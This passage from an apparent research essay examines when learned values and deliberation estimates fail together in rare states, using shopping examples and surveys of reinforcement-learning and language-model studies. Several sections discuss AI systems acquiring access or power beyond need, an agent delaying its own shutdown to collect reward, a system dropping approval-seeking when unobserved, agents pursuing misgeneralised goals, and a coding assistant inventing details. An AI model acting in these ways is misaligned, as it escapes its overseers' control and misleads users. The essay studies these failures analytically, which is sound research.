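Maze experiments separate unfamiliarity from difficulty more directly. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) examines models that write out a search before giving a route through a maze, and measures each maze's difficulty by the length of a standard algorithm's search. On new mazes of the kind used in training, the models wrote more when the maze was harder, with a correlation of 0.40. On a different kind of maze, the amount they wrote was almost unrelated to difficulty, with a correlation of 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (2025)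 tests mazes from five generators and also finds that the relationship disappears as the mazes become less like those in training.

These results support the claim that a learned sense of how much to think becomes unreliable in unfamiliar states, but not that it leads to too little thinking, because the length of the reasoning varied in both directions. The models also had no explicit choice of whether to reason, and the unfamiliar mazes were absent from training, not just rare in it.

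Outside mathematics, too much reasoning can also be a problem. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that errors were concentrated among extremely long responses to the most complex of its three sets of questions about what other people know or believe.

### Reports from deployed models

Some commercial models now make this choice in everyday use. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, says that the company's Claude models assess each request and decide whether reasoning would improve the answer. They may answer a simple factual question without reasoning. According to Anthropic, developers can use an effort setting or written instructions to influence how much the model reasons.

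In the spring of 2026, a user of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained that it had invented details. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, read five transcripts and replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. The data suggested that the model had reasoned too little on certain turns. It had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented a version number for a payment service, part of the identifier of a saved code change, and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user had asked for high effort throughout, so a low setting wasn't the cause. Cherny's temporary solution was to turn off the model's choice of how much to reason and give it a fixed amount.

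A deployed model may lack the reasoning it needs because of either a learned misjudgement or a software bug. Anthropic also found a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn.

The turns with invented details look like joint failures. The version number is an especially good candidate for a stale value, since version numbers keep changing after a model's training ends. But five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more in rare situations. The reply also leaves out how often the model skipped reasoning and was right. Reasoning alone could not have revealed the missing part of an identifier, although it might have led the model to look it up.

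## Can an instrumental goal outlive its purpose in this way?

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it leads to something else the agent wants, and should drop the goal when it no longer does. In a joint failure, the agent keeps pursuing the goal because its cached value is still high and the deliberation estimate is too low to make the agent check.

### One habit in two markets

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples picks up a voucher for cheese at a kiosk on her way into a market. The discount is worth 4 points to her and the trouble of stopping is worth −1, so she has learned a value of 3 for stopping and 0 for walking past. She stops every Friday at her local market and once every three years at the seaside, and she keeps separate values for the two places. Then both markets end the discount and announce the change only on a small notice at the entrance. The kiosks keep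 handing out vouchers, but stopping for one is now worth −1.

At the local market, feedback corrects her without her having to think about vouchers. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls below 0 after 14 wasted stops, or about three months. At the seaside she also needs 14 stops, which take 42 years. With 0.1 points of effort she could work out from the notice that the voucher is useless, and she would save 1 point on that visit alone. But she doesn't, because her deliberation estimate for the seaside is −0.08, the figure she carried over from her Fridays.

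She wastes 14 points in each market before she stops, so the total loss is no larger in the rare state. But the outdated goal lasts longer there, which matters if a single mistake can be serious, or if she moves to the seaside and starts seeing the kiosk every week.

An agent that repeats a step often will learn when the step stops working, but not always when it becomes unnecessary. Suppose a shopper stops at a cash machine every Friday because the cheese stall takes only cash. After the stall gets a card reader, she still gets her cheese each time she stops for cash, so repeating the trip would never show her that she can skip the stop.

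An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can also put a lot of intelligent effort into an outdated means. If the kiosk has moved, the woman may plan an efficient route to its new location without considering whether she needs a voucher, because her plan ends at the kiosk and the stored value there is 3.

### Telling an outdated means from an end

Someone watching her at the seaside couldn't tell whether she was acting on an outdated value or liked collecting vouchers. Making her deliberate should reveal which, because deliberation should remove an unrevised instrumental value but not an intrinsic one. If the voucher was only a means, she works out that stopping is worth −1 and walks past. If owning a voucher is worth 2 points to her in its own right, she gets −1 + 2 = 1 and still stops.

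In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a machine experiment that comes close to this. It would compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak planning and excessive habit. Two identical copies of an agent would learn which responses earn which rewards, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenters would then put both copies through outcome devaluation, as in the experiments with rats.

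Schulz and Scheuber point out that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so we can learn little from its behaviour alone. They would also check whether the agent still knows which response earns which reward, and then silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If habit was causing the useless responses, the agent should then stop making them. This is a form of forced deliberation, since only planning is left to choose the action. It works only if habits and planning occupy separate parts of the agent, which they don't in many neural networks.

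For the voucher case, an experimenter should break the link between the means and the end, as well as changing what the end is worth. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that an agent can adapt to a worthless reward without planning. The agent can store a prediction of which states will follow each action, known as a *successor representation*, and combine it with the current rewards. If cheese became worthless, the values of everything that leads to cheese would fall at once. But if the voucher stopped earning a discount, the stored prediction would be out of date.

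The experimenter also has to make sure the means has no other uses. Someone who no longer needs money to buy cheese can still spend it on other things, so if they keep collecting it after careful thought, they may still want it only as a means.

### Where the test fails

Deliberation won't expose an outdated value if the planner uses that value to score the outcomes. Rats seem to have this problem. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, they can learn what their actions lead to and are very sensitive to changes in an outcome's value. Yet rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't immediately press less when they are no longer hungry. They press less only after eating the food in the new state. Similarly, rats that had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry worked harder for it when thirsty only if they had first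 drunk it while thirsty.

A rat like this may correctly predict that pressing will bring food, but rate the food by a value it stored when it was hungry. The forced-deliberation test would then wrongly suggest that the rat valued pressing for its own sake. An experimenter can reduce this risk by letting the animal taste the food in its new state before the test. The mouse experiments in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* include this step, using sucrose.

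The test can also mislead in the other direction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where a coin always lay at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The agent's *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state during training, gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A planner that used these values would ignore the coin too.

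The critic's values also didn't match the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. If the agent had planned with its critic, it would presumably have stopped at the wall. An observer would have seen it stop running right and might have called that habit an outdated means, but the agent would only have replaced one wrong goal with another.

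Some agents may deliberate and then give the result too little weight. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a smoker who resolves to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but struggles to resist a packet of cigarettes. The paper models an action's value as a weighted average of its cached and planned values. For the woman's voucher, equal weights give (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so she still stops. She walks past only if the planned value has more than three-quarters of the weight. The test therefore works best when the experimenter can remove the cached value from the choice and the planner is adequately trained.

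### Keys and chests

A well-known early example of a means outliving its usefulness comes from the same work by Langosco and colleagues. They placed an agent in mazes with keys and chests, an idea Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. The agent picked up any key it reached. If it reached a chest while holding a key, the chest opened and the key was used up. Only opening chests earned reward, so keys had purely instrumental value.

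In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to pursue keys partly because they were a more frequent target than the reward.

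The agent had no planner or metacontroller, so this wasn't a joint failure. Mazes with surplus keys were also absent from its training, not just rare.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the experiment and varied how often the revealing mazes appeared. These had 10 keys and 3 chests, while the ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. Under standard training, agents kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of the mazes were revealing ones. The threshold depends on the task, and about 1% was enough in a maze where a mouse had to learn to go to a piece of cheese instead of a dish.

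Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that standard training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose the total reward in a maze is always between 0 and 1, and 1% of mazes are revealing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in every revealing maze loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may produce this agent if it stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. The agent could do very badly wherever revealing mazes are common. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

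They then tried programs that choose training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. One way to estimate this shortfall was to subtract the agent's recent average score in a maze from its best score there so far. When chests were scarce, the agent was unlikely to score well by chance, so its best score was too low and the shortfall looked small. With this estimate, the more flexible of the two programs did worse than standard training. When the researchers gave it the best possible score instead, it worked even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

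This is closer to a joint failure than the original experiment. The agent behaved wrongly in a certain kind of maze, and the estimate that should have revealed the problem failed there too, because the agent had few successes in such mazes. But the estimate determined what the agent practised, not whether it deliberated.

Outdated values can also survive a good deal of further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then trained copies of them to reach another, for 3 million steps each. When tested on pairs of objects, the resulting 108 agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second did not share. Each maze in the second stage contained only the new object, so the agents could not learn that the old one had become worthless. However, the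 old object had earned reward directly, so reaching it was never merely an instrumental goal.

### When the agent receives reward for the means

How much damage can it do to treat a means as an end? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an agent whose reward function gives some reward for reaching the means. Their example has three states:

- a common state with a reward of 0, where the agent usually spends a long time before it can leave;
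- a means with a reward of −1, which the agent has to pass through to reach the end;
- an end with a large reward M, which sends the agent back to the common state.

The agent can also stay at the means indefinitely. Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state when it tries to. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 points per step.

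Now suppose the reward function wrongly assigns M/20, or 5 points, to the means. By this measure, a full round earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 points per step, while staying at the means earns 5, so the agent stays there for good. Its true average reward is −1, the worst possible in this example. Any mistaken reward above about 0.99 would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that even slight confusion of reward with value leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

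The error can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, because they anticipate what comes next. A common method assumes they chose only by the reward within each clip, so it assigns reward to being close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single moves, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

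They find a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and its learned reward function gave it credit for climbing. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also describe a hypothetical agent that should shut down but receives reward for each step towards doing so. It might stay on to keep taking those steps.

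This work concerns errors in a learned reward function, so it is relevant to the consequences of mistaking a means for an end, but not to whether joint failure causes the mistake. A stale cached value usually has milder consequences. The woman stops at the kiosk once per visit, and each useless stop lowers the cached value. If vouchers gave her reward directly, she might stand at the kiosk all day, and deliberation wouldn't help, because staying would be right by her own reward function. The forced-deliberation test would correctly class the voucher as an end for her, even if the reward function's designer had meant it as a means.

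### Would a capable agent notice?

An AI system may learn in training that gaining access to more files, money or computing power helps it finish its tasks. It may rarely or never meet a situation in which it suddenly has far more power than it needs, or in which its overseers change. Its cached values would be largely untested in those situations, and its deliberation estimate might come from ordinary tasks. It could then keep acquiring access that no longer served any purpose, in just the situations where this mattered most for safety. The experiments with keys and mazes support part of this argument because they show small agents pursuing outdated goals in unfamiliar settings, though those agents had no option to deliberate.

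An instrumental goal that outlives its purpose is not always dangerous. Suppose a system asks for approval only because approval used to lead to reward. While it acts on the cached value, it keeps asking even when nobody is checking. If it deliberates, it may work out that it no longer needs to ask and drop a habit that its developers wanted to keep.

On the other hand, a capable agent might recognise such a situation as important and stop to think. A rough sense that the stakes were high would be enough, since in the earlier worked example, thinking was worthwhile in a rare state once a mistake could lose 0.175 points. However, the agent has to notice that something has changed. A message announcing new permissions is hard to miss, but if a monitoring system silently stops working, everything may still look normal.

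Tests of language models offer some support for this more optimistic view. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. In a simulated investment fund, models first had to maximise profit as a step towards their main goal of reducing emissions, then switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they strayed from the main goal afterwards. They failed to sell their old stocks, which their instructions required, more often than they bought the wrong new ones. The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never strayed in its purchases in 240 runs.

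In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and reversed the two goals. The newer models consistently recognised when the temporary goal had ended, and most then followed the main goal closely. They did worse when they took over from an older model that had failed to switch properly. After a long temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept stocks they should have sold. Later models have replaced all of these, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

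In both studies, the instructions described the first goal as temporary and specified what would end it. The models didn't have to judge whether to reconsider the goal, so the results are better evidence that a model can act on such a judgement than that it would make one unprompted. The temporary goal also came from the instructions, not from values learned in training.

An agent that reasons may still pursue a means that doesn't help it reach its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, navigate a grid by reasoning. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.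 In another grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

Bad planning may explain why the key seems to have some intrinsic value for the model under the forced-deliberation test, since the model failed about a quarter of the runs in the two-route grid even without a key. The model may also have associated keys with progress because they are usually useful in the text and games it learned from.

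## How can the two failures be kept from coinciding?

The two failures don't coincide in a rare state if the agent's stored value there is right or if the agent deliberates, so a remedy can either improve the value or make deliberation more likely. A remedy is much more useful if it doesn't depend on the agent first recognising that the state is rare, because neural networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs.

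### Deliberating at random

A designer can make the agent deliberate on a fixed share of its visits, chosen at random, even when the agent estimates that deliberating isn't worthwhile. This gives the agent observations it can get only by deliberating, and it doesn't need to know which states are rare.

Suppose deliberating would help on 40% of visits to a rare state. With a 10% floor on the probability of deliberating, each visit has a 4% chance of revealing a benefit, so ten visits have a 34% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of revealing at least one. With a 50% floor, that chance is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

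Most forced deliberation happens in common states, where it rarely helps. In the earlier example of 10,000 visits, joint failures lose the agent 33.9 points. A 10% floor would add about 980 deliberations, which take 49 points of effort and catch only about 3.4 errors. That effort exceeds the loss from all the joint failures, so the floor makes sense only if the agent learns from the added deliberations and the designer then lowers the floor.

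Brantley and colleagues' word-labelling program sometimes consults an expert at random, and does so less often as it gains experience. The chance of a random check is √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of checks so far and m is the number of mistakes they have revealed. With no mistakes, the chance is 50% after four checks and 10% after a hundred. The program counts separately for each label, so the rate for a rare label can stay high after the rate for a common one has fallen. It also gets some extra checks on very common labels, where disagreements are easy to miss. An agent could keep separate counts for each kind of state, but it would have to tell the kinds apart.

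Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, tried a 50% floor on language models, though for the opposite problem. Their models reasoned about every question, so ordinary training never produced a direct answer to learn from, and the researchers forced half of the training responses to skip reasoning. On MATH-500, the smaller model's responses eventually fell below 2,000 tokens, compared with about 3,500 under ordinary training. The trained model skipped reasoning on 87% of grade-school problems and 40% of AIME problems. Although it had trained only on mathematics, it skipped reasoning on just 16% of questions in a test covering 57 subjects, and it did better than the original model. This is encouraging because the model still reasoned in unfamiliar subjects where reasoning helped.

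*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reused the forcing method and also trained a version without it. On a set of altered grade-school problems, the version without forcing was about as accurate but used 1,652 tokens per answer, compared with 1,052 with forcing. Forcing taught the model where it could save effort, while the gains in accuracy came from other parts of the training. For an agent that hardly ever deliberates, I'd expect the observations supplied by forcing to improve accuracy rather than save effort, but neither experiment tests that.

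### Putting an age limit on cached values

An age limit makes the agent recompute any cached value older than T steps. If a state's value changes with probability 0.001 per step and T is 100, at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, of the values the agent uses are out of date. Without the limit, the figure was 50% for a state with d = 0.001 and 91% for one with d = 0.0001.

The table shows how often the limit makes the agent deliberate in a single state, assuming visits are random and each one refreshes the value.

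| Visitation frequency d | Visits per 10,000 steps | Share of visits where the value is too old | Recomputations per 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99% | 1 |

The agent recomputes on nearly every visit to the rarest state, but this takes little computation because there are so few visits. The limit adds the most computation in states that the agent visits about once every T steps. It also requires a lot of computation if the agent spends much of its time in many different rare states.

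How long should T be? *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, a 2010 paper on cached web content, proves that a single best interval exists under mild conditions when changes arrive at random. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) allows for various ways in which old content can do harm. In the simplest, the average loss per day is

C/T + h × c × T/2

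where C is the cost of a refresh, h is the daily chance of a change, and c is the daily loss while the value is stale. The best T is √(2C/(hc)). For the woman who stops at the cash machine, C is 0.1, h is 0.001 and c is 1/7, because she wastes a point every Friday once the stall takes cards. She should reconsider about every 37 days. The earlier estimate of 105 days was longer because it counted only the benefit on the next visit.

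The limit has to apply to each action separately. If one clock covered the whole place, her weekly visits would keep resetting it, but a clock for going straight would run out because those visits don't reset it.

A planning agent called Dyna-Q+ uses such a clock to encourage exploration. When it updates its values from simulated experience, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action it hasn't tried for τ steps, where κ is a small constant. In one well-known maze, a shortcut opens while the old route still works. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but the version without the bonus never did, because its model of the maze didn't contain one and more planning only strengthened its preference for the old route.

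The bonus is less useful when the old route stops working. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reran a maze of that kind, and the agent averaged 47 rewards with the bonus and 52 without it. Most of the gap arose before the maze changed, and afterwards the two did about equally well. An agent can discover a blocked route by failing to get through, but the woman's detour never fails, so she needs the clock to prompt her to reconsider it.

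A neural network with shared weights doesn't record when the agent last visited each state. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes substitutes for visit counts, such as *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how familiar a state is from similar states. A pseudo-count can be positive for a state the agent has never visited, and it doesn't measure the time since the last visit. An agent could keep a separate dated log of its visits, but it would have to decide which entries describe the same state.

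Language-model agents that keep written memories can easily date them. An age limit on those memories could help because the agents are poor at noticing indirect signs of change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *STALE* that models often accept an outdated assumption in a user's question and struggle to recognise when one change makes related memories invalid. Their prototype looks for affected memories whenever new information arrives. This can catch outdated memories sooner than an age limit, but only if some news reaches the agent.

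### Giving rare states more weight

Training on experience weights each state by how often the agent visits it. A designer can change this with *importance weights*, which multiply each example's error by

weight = share wanted in training / actual share

Suppose rare states make up 1% of visits and the designer wants them to count for 10%. Each rare example then gets a weight of 10, and each common one gets a weight of 0.91. The designer can raise the weight further where mistakes are especially harmful.

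Large weights make the results noisier, because a few examples then have most of the influence. A standard measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. With the weights above, 10,000 visits are equivalent to about 5,500 equally weighted ones. If rare states count for half of the training, the figure falls to about 400. Weighting whole sequences of steps is worse because the weights multiply, so ten steps with a weight of 2 each have a combined weight of 1,024. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) notes that weighting individual states instead can greatly reduce the variance.

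Weights also don't increase the number of visits to rare states, but oversampling does if the designer has a simulator. *FIRE* (2022) trains an agent to manage computing services and simulates rare failures more often than they really happen. If a failure has a real probability of 0.001 and a simulated probability of 0.1, its correction weight is 0.01. This weight stops the agent from overestimating how likely failures are, while the agent still gets more practice at handling them.

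Giving rare states more weight can make the values of common states less accurate. The earlier network with a single adjustable number settled on 7.99 for a common state worth 8 and a rare one worth 0. With equal weights it would settle on 4, which is wrong by 4 for both. A larger network can usually fit both states, but then the weights may stop mattering. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights had a clear effect early in training, but that after enough training even ratios as extreme as 256 to 1 mostly made no visible difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in networks trained to tell cats from dogs. The effect fades because a network that fits every training example has hardly any error left for the weights to multiply.

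*Worst-group training* runs into this problem too. It divides the examples into groups and minimises the average error of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) on photographs of birds, among other tasks. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On photographs of faces, worst-group training and ordinary training at first both reached 41.1% on the worst group.

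The method worked well once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.6% for birds and 86.7% for faces. With early stopping, average accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points lower than under ordinary training.

Somebody has to label the groups for training, although the network doesn't have to recognise them when it is in use. The labels can include seaside markets if the designer thought of them, but not rare states that nobody anticipated. The same method could train a deliberation estimate, with missed opportunities to deliberate counted as the error, but Sagawa and colleagues tested it only on image recognition and text classification.

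### Learning which states to replay

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a designer can let the agent learn where its offline updates do most good. Burega, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Gradient Search Control*, built an agent that learns a probability for each state and uses it to choose where to start its simulated experiences. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It updates its values from simulated experience, using the current probabilities.
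2. It calculates how a real experience would change those values further.
3. It adjusts the probabilities so that simulated updates would have brought the values closer to that result.

They tested it in a T-shaped maze where the reward moved from one end of the crossbar to the other every 600 episodes. The agent learned to replay states in the crossbar, where values changed with each move, rather than in the stem, where they stayed the same. It also avoided replaying the end points, where its model predicted the wrong reward. It collected more reward than an agent that replayed all states equally. When both had to learn their models, it also beat a strategy that the researchers had designed using their knowledge of the maze.

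This is good evidence that an agent can learn where updates are useful, but the method may make the problem worse for rare states. The agent judges its simulated updates by real experience, and a state with d = 0.0001 supplies only one in 10,000 of those experiences. In a larger maze with two rooms, the agent gave little probability to states far from the shortest routes, which was efficient as long as it had no reason to go there. The method also needs a separate number for each state, which is impractical in a large environment.

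### Training the two estimates differently

Training the two estimates differently could make them less likely to fail in the same states. In the example with 10,000 visits, the agent misses 60% of errors in rare states and 5% in common states. If different training lowered the rate in rare states to 5% as well, joint failures would fall from 33.9 to 11.9, even if the cached values did not improve.

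Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested something close to this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Their language model had learned to answer questions from one collection, and they tested it on an equal mix of questions from that collection and an unfamiliar one. The system could withhold an answer that was likely to be wrong. In some versions, a separate program, the *calibrator*, predicted whether the answer was right. The table shows how many questions each version could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

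| What decides whether to answer | Share of questions answered |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own confidence | 48.2% |
| The model's own confidence, after it also trains on a third collection | 51.8% |
| A calibrator trained on familiar questions that the model had not seen | 53.7% |
| A calibrator trained on those and on the third collection | 56.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% |

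Training a calibrator on the third collection worked better than training the model on it, although even a calibrator trained without it did better than the retrained model. The third collection differed from the unfamiliar test questions, so the designer didn't have to predict exactly what the system would meet. But the calibrator still fell far short of perfect knowledge, and the unfamiliar questions weren't rare, since they made up half of the test.

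When Labiosa and Hanna trained their metacontroller without separate data, using only tasks the fast policy knew, it learned never to plan. That was right for those tasks, but the metacontroller would have had no experience of planning helping when the fast policy was unsure. Separate inputs, such as disagreement among networks, therefore help only if the training includes cases where they matter.

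### Deliberating by default

An agent can also start by assuming that deliberation is worthwhile and stop only when experience shows otherwise. If the woman's weight for "seaside" began at 0.2 instead of 0, her deliberation estimate would be +0.12 instead of −0.08, and she would deliberate on her first visit. If deliberation never helped, she would stop after 11 attempts, having lost 1.1 points. That loss is small for one state, where a single success gains her 3 points, but an agent that met a thousand new kinds of state would lose 1.1 points in each one where deliberation never helped.

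Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, apply this default to language models that store the results of earlier reasoning. The model keeps reasoning afresh until the stored answer has passed enough checks. Suppose a good stored answer is right 95% of the time and a bad one 50%, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of trusting a bad one. Each check of a good answer then supplies, on average,

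0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.495

units of evidence. The agent needs ln(1/0.05), or about 3, so it needs n ≈ 6 checks. If it starts again after every change, the share of visits on which it still has to reason is approximately

1 − e^(−hn/d)

For h = 0.001, this is 6% in a state with d = 0.1, 45% at d = 0.01, and over 99% at d = 0.001. Facts about rarely visited states change before the agent can finish checking them. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the accepted risk is small, no safe method that judges each stored answer only by its own checked results can do much better in the worst case. So in these states, deliberating almost every time is about the best a cautious agent can do.

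The agent also has to notice when an answer it trusts becomes unreliable. Many systems add a point for each success and subtract one for each failure, so an answer that is wrong 25% of the time keeps gaining points. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a sound answer fails 5% of the time, each failure should count about seven times as much as a success. In one of their tests, a change in the facts cut a stored answer's accuracy from 100% to 37%, and their method dropped it at the fourth check. The simpler counters kept it until the end of the test and gave 2,427 outdated answers, compared with 29 for their method. Four checks are quick in a state the agent visits often, but at d = 0.0001 they take at least 40,000 steps.

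This default can also lose most of the benefit of caching. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes systems that store a language model's answers and decide for each new question whether to reuse the answer to a similar question or call the model again. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested a system of this kind that calls the model until a stored answer has at least four real observations. The system's error rate stayed far below the target, but it reused answers for at most a few percent of questions, because differently worded versions of the same question matched different stored answers and few of those answers reached four observations.

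An agent that divides its experience too finely treats almost everything as unfamiliar. If it divides too coarsely, it treats the seaside market as just another market and never applies the default there. The agent has to avoid mistaking a rare state for a familiar one, but it doesn't have to detect that the state is rare.

The habit of deliberating can also be hard to unlearn. In *Ada-RS* (2026), researchers trained a language model that reasoned about everything on pairs of better and worse responses, hoping to make it more selective, but it kept reasoning about everything. It became selective when they filtered the training examples by how efficiently each one reached an answer.

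Forced deliberation, age limits and deliberation by default all rely on the planner as well. In the earlier example, where an error loses 1 point, they would worsen the agent's results in any rare state where the planner is wrong more than about 24% of the time.
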